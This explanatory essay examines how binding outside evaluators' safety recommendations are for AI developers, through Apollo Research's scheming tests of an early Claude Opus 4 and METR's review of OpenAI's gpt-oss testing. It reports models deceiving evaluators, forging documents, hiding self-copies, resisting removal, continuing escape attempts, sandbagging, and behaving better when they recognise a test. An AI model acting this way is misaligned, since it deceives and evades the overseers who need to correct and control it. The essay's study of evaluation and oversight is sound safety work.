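# Should AI Developers Have to Follow Evaluators' Safety Recommendations?

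## What evaluators recommend and what developers can be made to do

In third-party evaluation of AI, people outside a company test its models and inspect its safety practices. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and on severe harms: help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that deceive the people who run them or escape their control. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, also test them. Outside evaluators check that work, run their own tests, and often recommend changes, but laws and contracts rarely require developers to make those changes.

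### Evaluators and their access

Nonprofits have done much of the best-known evaluation work. METR measures how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own, and studies how a developer might lose control of such agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. SecureBio tests models for biological risk. Commercial firms do similar work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. Governments have their own evaluators, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test some models before release. A developer may use all three kinds of evaluator. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with METR, Apollo, the security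 firm Pattern Labs and both government institutes.

Anyone can test a public model. METR did so with several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists under "no company involvement". For anything more, an evaluator generally needs the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. With "black-box" access, an evaluator types in questions and reads the answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and "white-box" access gives access to the model's internal numbers. A separate category covers training data, source code, internal documents, and versions of the model that will answer harmful requests. Most evaluators get only black-box access.

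Government institutes also test by agreement. In *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), OpenAI described giving the British institute in-depth access to its systems and non-public testing resources, and meeting with it roughly weekly, so that the institute could attack its safeguards against biological misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, leaves it to developers to bring in assessors at the times and depths they think will yield useful results.

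Outside testing has often come late. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Brundage and colleagues found that testing windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and often shrank to days. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies committed to embedded assessments, which GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

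Money complicates the relationship between evaluators and developers less than one might expect. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. But even unpaid evaluators need developers to grant them access for future assessments, and Brundage and colleagues point to this dependence as a source of subtle pressure to soften criticism.

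### Four things an outside body can produce

A finding is a statement of what the evaluator observed or concluded. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither finding includes a request for action, so Anthropic could accept both and carry on as before.

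A recommendation is an evaluator's advice on what the developer should do. The Frontier Model Forum explains that outsiders who review a developer's testing methods may recommend extra test scenarios to close a gap, or a scoring guide that leaves less to the scorer's opinion. Turning a finding into a recommendation takes judgment. An evaluator who finds that a test missed something might advise repeating the test, adding a safeguard, or delaying the launch, and two evaluators with the same evidence could disagree about which to recommend.

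An audit opinion is narrower and states whether a company's conduct or claims meet a given standard. Information security has had such audits for years. An ISO 27001 certificate, for example, shows customers that an auditor has checked a company's security management against that international standard. Some AI developers already use conventional security auditors, but auditing the safety of AI itself is a young practice. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, while evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or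 of the organisation that runs it.

By that definition, they wrote in January 2026, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist. They proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much trust an audit deserves. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could expect to catch even a well-resourced company that was trying to cheat. These levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion. They do not settle what the company must do about it, and an audit of the highest grade could still end in advice that the company is free to decline. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the practice they propose.)

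Auditors often have no standard to audit against. Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, doubts that it is timely to talk of auditing at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, much of what the industry calls auditing will for now produce findings and recommendations, because auditors cannot certify compliance without a written standard.

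An order is a command from a body with the legal power to give it. For example, the United States began requiring companies to get approval before selling new drugs after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. If the regulator refuses approval, the company may not sell the drug, even if it disagrees with the regulator's reasoning.

Of the four, only an order is binding by itself. The others have force only if somebody else attaches a consequence to them. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacks a clean audit opinion, or a government department could decline to buy its models. Brundage and colleagues favour using both insurance and public purchasing this way. The pressure would then come from the insurer or the buyer, with the auditor supplying only the information.

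### Advice that goes unheeded or unseen

A developer can usually ignore an evaluator's recommendation without breaking any rule. Evaluators worry about this even where their access is improving. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Developers sometimes act on what evaluators find. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then fixed, and OpenAI said its work with the institutes led to improvements in its monitoring and its enforcement of usage policies. But companies have much more reason to publicise advice they took than advice they turned down, so the known examples are a poor guide to how often developers reject advice.

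The second problem, invisibility, makes the first one harder to study, partly because of nondisclosure agreements. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 classify both the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator under such a contract may be unable to reveal what it advised or what it agreed to keep confidential.

A developer that controls the scope of an evaluation can limit the recommendations before anyone writes them. An evaluator who never sees a company's monitoring system cannot recommend repairing it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review for METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and was "relatively lightweight". If a review doesn't disclose such limits, readers might take its silence about a subject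 for approval.

Developers may also review a draft before it is published. OpenAI's excerpts required written approval before publication, which the company said was to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. When developers hold a veto, some reviews may go unpublished, and outsiders can't tell how many. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) therefore asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms on which they work.

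Evaluators also hold back voluntarily. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged, as few evaluators have, that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the project. It offered participants a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic points out that certain safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators accept this in their own work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with facts about unreleased models reserved for the researchers directly involved. Brundage and colleagues also accept these reasons, but judge that they fall far short of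 explaining how little the public now learns.

### Five levels of obligation

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model on questions about handling dangerous viruses, and the model scores just below the level at which the developer's own policy calls for extra safeguards. The evaluator suspects that the test underestimated the model, because it used plain questions and a determined user would try worked examples, many attempts, or a connection to a search tool. The evaluator therefore recommends that the developer "repeat the biology test with stronger prompting before release". How binding this recommendation is depends on the arrangement under which the evaluator made it.

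| Level | Who decides | What the public sees | What follows from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer agrees to disclosure | Nothing |
| Published advice | The developer | The recommendation | Possible criticism from customers, the press or lawmakers |
| Duty to respond with reasons | The developer, which must explain its decision | The recommendation and the answer, if the rule makes both public | No penalty for refusing; a penalty for failing to answer |
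| Escalation of unresolved concerns | A board or regulator, within its existing powers | Often nothing, unless that authority publishes | The higher authority takes up the dispute and may overrule the developer |
| Binding requirement or release hold | Whoever the law or contract names | At least a delay, if the release date was public | Legal or contractual penalties if the developer goes ahead anyway |

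Recommendations can be binding or voluntary regardless of how much the public is told. A regulator could block a release without telling the public why, and a developer with no duty to comply could still answer its critics in public.

If the recommendation to run a second test is confidential, it goes into a private report, and a manager may decide to launch on schedule rather than accept a fortnight's delay. If the model later turns out to be more dangerous than its score suggested, nobody outside can discover that an evaluator had asked for the test. But evaluators can give private advice and also report publicly. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each participating company as well as a public one. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

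An evaluator can also publish its recommendation to repeat a test on its website. If the recommendation appears a week before the launch, a hospital or bank that plans to use the model can ask the developer whether it repeated the test. If it appears a month after the launch, readers learn only what the developer might have done. In either case, the developer may say nothing.

A duty to respond requires the developer to answer the evaluator's recommendations, but not to follow them. The developer might write that it will repeat the test by a given date, that it has already tried stronger prompting and got the same score, or that it thinks the test is a bad measure of real danger. Any of these answers satisfies the duty. The rule has to specify how full an answer must be, because otherwise "we disagree" would be enough. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can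 download. It recorded which of its assessors' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for not adopting the rest.

An evaluator that finds the answer unconvincing can escalate the matter beyond management. It might go to a safety committee of the company's board, which can tell management to run the test, or to a regulator, which can do only what its statute allows and may be limited to asking questions. GovAI calls for clear escalation mechanisms in embedded assessments. Brundage and colleagues would send the full, unredacted audit report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators, so that the people at the top don't have to rely on management's summary. The board may still side with management, in which case the company releases the model without the test.

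At the last level, the developer can no longer choose whether to follow the recommendation. A binding requirement would oblige it to repeat the biology test. A release hold would go further and keep the model off the market until a named person or body declared the concern resolved, so repeating the test would not be enough if the score was alarming. Both need more exact wording than the evaluator's sentence. Unless someone defines "stronger prompting", sets a deadline and checks the result, the developer cannot know when it has complied. "Release" needs a definition too. Employees may use a model inside the company long before customers do, and Apollo Research warns that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise in that period. A hold that covers only public release would not restrict employees' use.

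## Apollo Research's advice not to deploy an early Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most powerful model. Apollo Research had tested a version earlier than the one released and advised against deploying it. No law required Anthropic to follow or publish that advice, but Anthropic included it in the safety report released with the model.

### What Apollo tested and advised

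Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo examined an early snapshot of Opus 4, a copy from partway through training, to see whether it could deceive and sabotage, and how readily it did so.

Apollo's tests put a model in a simulated workplace, give it a goal, and let it discover that the people in charge want something else. In one scenario, the model learns that a successor with a different goal is about to replace it, and it can copy itself over the successor. In another, it learns that its developers would withdraw it if it scored high on a test, which gives it a reason to sandbag, or answer badly on purpose.

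The results depend heavily on how strongly the instructions emphasize a goal. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, from June 2025, describes three settings. Under a "strong goal nudge", the instructions might tell the model to promote renewable energy and add that nothing else matters. With no nudge, they only state the goal. For the sandbagging test, Apollo also tried giving the model no goal, so any scheming had to come from what the model had learned in training.

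The early snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes doubled down on its deception when Apollo questioned it afterwards. Even without encouragement, it schemed at least occasionally in almost every test. In the most extreme run, at a fictional farming company, the model forged a "legally binding" commitment to animal welfare with invented signatories. It then drafted a press release about the commitment, hid backup copies of itself, and wrote scripts to restore its preferred settings after its removal. Apollo noted that the plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, because the model had set up one script incorrectly.

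Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. It also found the snapshot worse than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. But where deception would help the snapshot reach its goal, it schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally."

Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had published this in a full safety report at launch, when Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for releasing their reports late or not at all.

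### Anthropic's explanation and its fixes

Anthropic accepted most of Apollo's findings. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in the snapshot, and it called the increase since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning".

Anthropic attributed most, but not all, of the problem to excessive obedience. A business building on the model supplies standing instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of a conversation. Early snapshots would follow these instructions even when they led to serious crime. One, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so excessive obedience would also make it too ready to scheme. Anthropic added that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to judge how often the model would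 scheme in real use.

While investigating the obedience problem, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a dataset out of the model's training. It was the only dataset at that stage that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic restored it and made several other changes to the training, because it doubted that the omission was the only cause.

To check the result, Anthropic gave the model system prompts with instructions to deceive and harm its users, for example by selling sham medical products through a health advice app. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Getting the final model to help with serious crimes generally took both a harmful system prompt and long passages that the attacker had written in the model's voice.

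This is good evidence that Anthropic largely fixed the obedience problem. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a model could refuse to sell fake medicine and still deceive its developers to protect a goal. To test for scheming, Anthropic relied mainly on an automated tool that has one AI model try to draw bad behaviour out of another across many invented situations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results for the final model on Apollo's tests, but judging from similar scenarios, it believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models.

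Anthropic also disclosed that if the final model believed it had already begun to escape from the company's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic had mostly not fixed this problem and had trained against it only very late. The company argued that its security would stop such an escape and that its models generally avoided starting one.

Anthropic's executives defended the release. Jan Leike, who heads the company's safety efforts, said "I think we ended up in a really good spot" in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, though not in response to Apollo. It designed them mainly for the risk that the model would help someone build biological or similar weapons, which it could not rule out.

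### Whether Apollo tested the released model

A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such advice, and then not hire it again for the final evaluations. The contributor liked the safety report overall and thought companies that admitted no risks were far worse. The criticism is fair for the period before the release, but Apollo tested the released model afterwards. In June, with Anthropic's permission, Apollo published a comparison of it with the early snapshot.

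Apollo pooled the results of seven tests. Without a nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the strong nudge, the rate of scheming did not change significantly. Results improved on four tests and worsened on three.

So Anthropic was right that the model had improved, but its belief that the model now behaved much like others already in use seems less well supported. The results also don't quite fit Anthropic's explanation. If obedience to prompts caused most of the scheming, the fixes should have helped most where the prompt pushed hardest, but they helped least there. Perhaps an order to promote renewable energy above all else doesn't look harmful, so a model that has learned to resist harmful prompts still follows it. Apollo also warns that its strong-nudge results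 are hard to interpret because they mix a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to do so.

Anthropic could not have made this comparison alone. Apollo never shared the full details of its tests, according to Anthropic's (2025) pilot sabotage risk report, a later assessment of whether the model might act against the company's interests. An evaluator has good reason to keep its tests private, because a developer that has them may train its model on them, even by accident, and make the results worthless. But if the tests stay private, only the evaluator can run the same test before and after a fix.

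A developer that checks its own fix chooses the test, and will probably choose one based on its own theory of what went wrong. If that theory is incomplete, the fix and the test are likely to miss the same thing. The developer also has a product to launch. An evaluator who repeats the original test learns whether the behaviour that prompted the advice has stopped, whatever caused it.

The lower rate of scheming that Apollo measured doesn't settle whether the model is fit for release, because nobody had agreed beforehand how low the rate needed to be, and Apollo published its comparison without a new recommendation. Customers had also been using Claude Opus 4 for weeks by then, so even a much worse result could not have delayed the launch.

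### Whether the advice changed anything

In its June follow-up, Apollo said it remained unsure whether its advice had been appropriate or too cautious. It called the advice a "soft recommendation" to hold the snapshot back until Anthropic had done further investigation and safety training. Apollo had not known how Anthropic trained the model, or what protections it had added in training and would add at deployment. Apollo also found it hard to predict real-world behaviour from the tests it had at the time.

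Apollo offered a replacement because some readers had misunderstood the original sentence. In the new version, Apollo warned that everyday users were likely to encounter some forms of deception. It recommended that Anthropic investigate where the scheming came from, especially when the model had not been nudged towards it, and do more safety training before deploying the model. This advice is much more useful because it sets out work that Anthropic could do and an outsider could check, whereas the original advised against deploying one snapshot without giving any conditions under which Apollo would drop its objection.

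Under the revised wording, Anthropic had arguably done much of what Apollo wanted before the release. It had looked for a cause, found at least part of one, and trained the model further. But in its published reply, Anthropic focused on forceful prompts and did not separately explain the scheming that occurred without a nudge. Nor did it address the advice against internal deployment there. Anthropic's wider assessment drew on internal and external pilot use of the model before release, but Anthropic did not say in the reply whether staff had used the snapshot that Apollo tested.

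Anthropic produced a safer model after Apollo objected, but that doesn't show that Apollo's advice caused the improvement. Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself, and might have found and restored the missing dataset without Apollo's involvement.

Anthropic wrote in the pilot sabotage risk report that early evaluations of the model's behaviour influenced training mainly at a high level, for example in how much harmlessness training it used and how far that training emphasised system prompts. This matches the fixes to Claude Opus 4, but the passage covers early evaluations in general, not Apollo's specifically. Anthropic also made a few dozen training exercises with its own auditing tool and saw no appreciable change in the model as a result. Establishing the effect of Apollo's advice would require a dated record of when it arrived, who read it, and which changes to training they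 then ordered. While METR was reviewing the company's risk assessment, Anthropic did give it Apollo's private report, which included some details missing from the public version.

### Apollo's later work on Claude

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's contributions to developers' safety reports up to July 2026. Two of these concern Claude models released after Opus 4, and neither led to a published recommendation on deployment.

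Apollo tested a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* presents the results as preliminary and says that Apollo produced them on fairly short notice. Apollo found less strategic deception than in comparison models and none of the escalating sabotage it had seen in the early Opus 4, so it had less reason to object to deployment. But Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being under evaluation 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1, and in at least some cases it was more likely to behave honestly when it did so. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rates.

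Anthropic handled the difference between tested and released versions better this time. It gave Apollo a snapshot from late in development and reported no significant differences between that snapshot and the released model on the qualities tested, though readers still had to rely on Anthropic's own account of this.

Apollo reached no conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 that could have supported a recommendation, so its silence on deployment was not approval. It received one early version on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of the model, but its output frequently mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little more without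 substantial new experiments, which would have taken a significant amount of time. According to the summary, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

The UK AI Security Institute did report conclusions on the same model, but on a narrower question. It spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances of it. Anthropic says the institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model as well as the snapshot. Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 had lacked such a check on the released version at launch. But the institute, too, warned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, the model chose correctly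 80% of the time.

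## METR's 17 recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released its downloadable model gpt-oss in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. METR gave OpenAI 17 recommendations about how it was testing the model for danger. These were narrower than the one broad recommendation Apollo had given Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. METR and OpenAI both later published accounts of how OpenAI responded.

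### Why the advice had to come before the release

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can add safeguards after launch or cut off a customer who misuses the model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, so it can do neither. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that the company would have no way to revoke their access. Recommendations made after the launch could only have helped with the next model.

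OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled group with specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned (further trained) the larger model as such an attacker might, until it stopped refusing harmful requests and was as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Then they compared it with other open models and with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below "High". Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

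The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. In biology it roughly matched or slightly beat the best existing open models. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability level.

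Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated this work, so OpenAI instead asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies hacking by AI, to review its methods. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. They could also question the authors for an hour. OpenAI received the recommendations before it ran its experiments on gpt-oss, so it could still change the experiments. METR's advice also went to the Safety Advisory Group, which would judge the results.

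### How OpenAI limited the advice

OpenAI gave the evaluators written guidelines on which recommendations it would consider. According to METR's account of the review, a recommendation had to relate to catastrophic risk and concern either additional tests or better elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out in 14 business days with data it could obtain.

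METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or assess the model's overall capabilities. It also accepted OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker, which left some dangers out of scope. METR gives the example of dangers from a model that a biology start-up makes by heavily retraining gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes for others to build on.

An earlier version of the guidelines also invited advice on mitigations, which reduce a danger rather than measure it. The later version left them out, and METR mentions the change in a footnote without giving a reason. METR still suggested one mitigation, which it rated low priority and OpenAI did not adopt.

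The 14-day limit had a practical purpose, because OpenAI could not have used slower advice before its planned launch. But setting the limit also meant treating the launch date as fixed. If an evaluator had thought OpenAI needed a three-month laboratory study to see how much the model helped real novices, the guidelines would have ruled out that recommendation, even though OpenAI could postpone the launch but could never take back the weights once they were released.

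### Eight of 17, or nine

METR marked six of its recommendations as high urgency. Its figures for how many OpenAI implemented break down as follows.

| Type of recommendation | High urgency | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
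| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI implemented slightly less than half of METR's recommendations, but nearly all of the ones METR considered most urgent. It was much more willing to push the model harder on existing tests than to add new ones.

According to METR, OpenAI's model card lists 9 of the 17 recommendations as incorporated, while METR counts 8. The difference is probably due to METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed.

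That explanation fits, but the model card doesn't confirm it, because it gives no separate figure for METR. OpenAI reports that the three evaluators made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the evaluators had labelled high urgency. That 9 is a count across all three evaluators, not a figure for METR.

The two organisations' figures also conflict elsewhere. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made five. Even if all five were high urgency, adding METR's six gives only 11, but OpenAI counted 12. OpenAI's totals imply that it acted on only two of the less urgent recommendations, whereas METR alone counts three. Perhaps OpenAI merged overlapping recommendations and used the highest urgency that any evaluator had assigned. A numbered list of all 22, with the evaluator and outcome for each, would have shown why the figures differ.

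### The ProtocolQA checks

Two of METR's high-urgency recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Each question describes a procedure with a serious mistake and the failed result, and the model has to fix the procedure. This skill matters for biological weapons because a novice trying to make one will often need to find out why an experiment failed.

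METR focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already scored above the expert baseline. It therefore looked likely to decide whether a model counted as High. If the test was faulty, or if gpt-oss did badly on it only because it lacked relevant training, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that the model was safe to release.

METR asked OpenAI to check the robustness of the ProtocolQA test, and OpenAI did. An earlier version had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It confirmed that the fine-tuned model never refused a question, so wrong answers reflected a lack of ability. It also added a similar test, TroubleshootingBench, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own labs and that are not available online, so a model could not do well by remembering or looking up a published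 answer.

METR also recommended fine-tuning the model on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. Even after this training, the model scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA and below OpenAI's threshold on the new test.

The advice left OpenAI's conclusion unchanged but made it more believable. Correcting the test lowered scores, and the extra training should have raised them, so the changes were not all in OpenAI's favour.

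### The criteria for "High"

METR's other major concern was how OpenAI would decide that a model had reached the High level. The safety framework defines that level in words, so OpenAI has to determine which test results meet the definition. METR asked OpenAI to set clear criteria and to justify both the criteria and its use of ProtocolQA.

OpenAI did explain why it used ProtocolQA, saying that the test measured error detection, which its other tests missed. On the criteria themselves, it answered that the decision was "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them, or how it had registered them.

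In the model card, every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%). Whether gpt-oss exceeded the threshold therefore depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI says its indicative threshold is the 80th-percentile expert. By that standard, all the models would have exceeded the threshold on the laboratory knowledge test.

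OpenAI lists "expert baseline clarity" among the recommendations it implemented, but the published baselines are not entirely clear. The model card describes the 54% mark on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile.

There is a case for allowing some judgment, because a test can turn out to be flawed, as the early ProtocolQA did, and a rigid rule would give the wrong answer. METR accepts that thresholds may need to change when developers add new tests. It proposes that developers regularly update concrete thresholds and show them to the public or to outside evaluators before running the tests. That would let OpenAI revise a bad threshold but prevent it from choosing one after seeing the scores.

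### What OpenAI declined, and why

OpenAI declined 11 of the 22 recommendations. METR confirms that OpenAI gave the evaluators its reasons, but the public model card describes and explains only the three that evaluators had labelled high urgency.

One recommendation was to let the model make several attempts at each task on every test and use the best one. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little benefit from doing it on every test. Results from Wallace and colleagues partly support that expectation. Several such methods improved scores on hacking challenges by no more than four percentage points, and taking the most common of many answers did not help on one of the biology tests.

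Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it imperfectly captures real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap, and added that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. The last recommendation was to estimate how much an open model could help attackers with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, because most of its tests used harmless stand-in questions, which closed models rarely refused.

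None of the three matches any of METR's six high-urgency items, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang, but the model card does not attribute any recommendation to a particular evaluator. Several recommendations that OpenAI adopted also match none of those six items, such as updating a virology test to the latest version and having its own researchers check that the fine-tuning settings were the best available.

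Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company for publishing which recommendations it had adopted, although he did not always follow its reasoning. His comment appears in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

### The passage OpenAI had METR remove

OpenAI's right to approve evaluators' publications applied to METR's account of the review. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit as a result. METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's response on the criteria for High. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the contents of such drafts confidential.

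Comparing the draft with the final paper is one of the best ways to see what an evaluator's advice changed, though a company has ordinary reasons to keep drafts private, and staff may write more candidly if they know that nobody will quote their drafts. The edit concerned the one high-urgency item that METR thought OpenAI had not fully addressed. Readers know that METR considered the differences worth mentioning, but they cannot tell whether OpenAI's explanation of its criteria became clearer or vaguer.

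METR disclosed the edit and its subject, which is much better than saying nothing. Without METR's account, readers would have had only the model card, in which OpenAI says it "clarified the preparedness criteria".

### What an adoption count can hide

OpenAI adopted 8 of METR's 17 recommendations, but its record looks much better on the urgent ones, where it adopted 5 of 6. The urgent rate is more informative because a sensible developer with limited time would start with those, though it gives every urgent item the same weight. Most of the urgent recommendations would improve the measurement of what gpt-oss could do. The request for criteria was about what level of ability would be too dangerous, which better measurements cannot settle.

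A count also has to record a partly followed recommendation as either implemented or not. METR asked for plots showing how scores in biology and cybersecurity changed as the model got more computing time. It counted this recommendation as implemented, though it credited OpenAI with plots for only one test. METR may have understated OpenAI's work, since the paper also has such plots for hacking challenges. Advice about multiple attempts appears on both of OpenAI's lists. The company counts its trial of one such method in cybersecurity as implemented, and the proposal to use a similar method on every test as declined.

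A recommendation can also be "implemented" without having caused the change. The extra training on faulty laboratory procedures may have had two causes. The model card presents it as a response to the evaluators, while Wallace and colleagues attribute it to their own early experiments, which had shown troubleshooting to be the model's weakest area compared with experts.

The most serious gap in METR's 17 recommendations is that OpenAI's guidelines kept METR from saying whether to publish the weights or whether the model was High. OpenAI could therefore have adopted every recommendation without hearing METR's view on the release. Thezvi argued that releasing gpt-oss was a huge mistake, mainly because Chinese companies could use the model's visible reasoning to copy OpenAI's methods. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi cites, thought the release made the world safer on balance,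 but he put the chance that people would later judge the model to have been High at about 25%.

A developer could raise its adoption rate by narrowing the scope until only easy requests remained, as could evaluators by asking for little. There is no sign that either happened here, and METR's repeated questions about the criteria suggest that it was willing to press an awkward point. But anyone comparing adoption rates between companies would need to see the guidelines as well as the totals.

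### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it hoped to use this kind of review in other cases, but its only example was gpt-oss. A similar record for a later model is hard to find, though OpenAI may have included one in a later safety report. METR lists three evaluations of OpenAI models since gpt-oss, of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. In these, METR studied what the models could do, and such studies don't necessarily produce recommendations for OpenAI to accept or decline.

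The criteria METR asked about have since become more important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI can still add safeguards to these models because they are closed. Unclear criteria would do more damage with another open model that scored close to High, because OpenAI would have to decide whether the model was High before publishing weights it could not recall.

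OpenAI also kept control over publication after the gpt-oss review. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the final model and its unedited reasoning, but METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing (METR, 2026).

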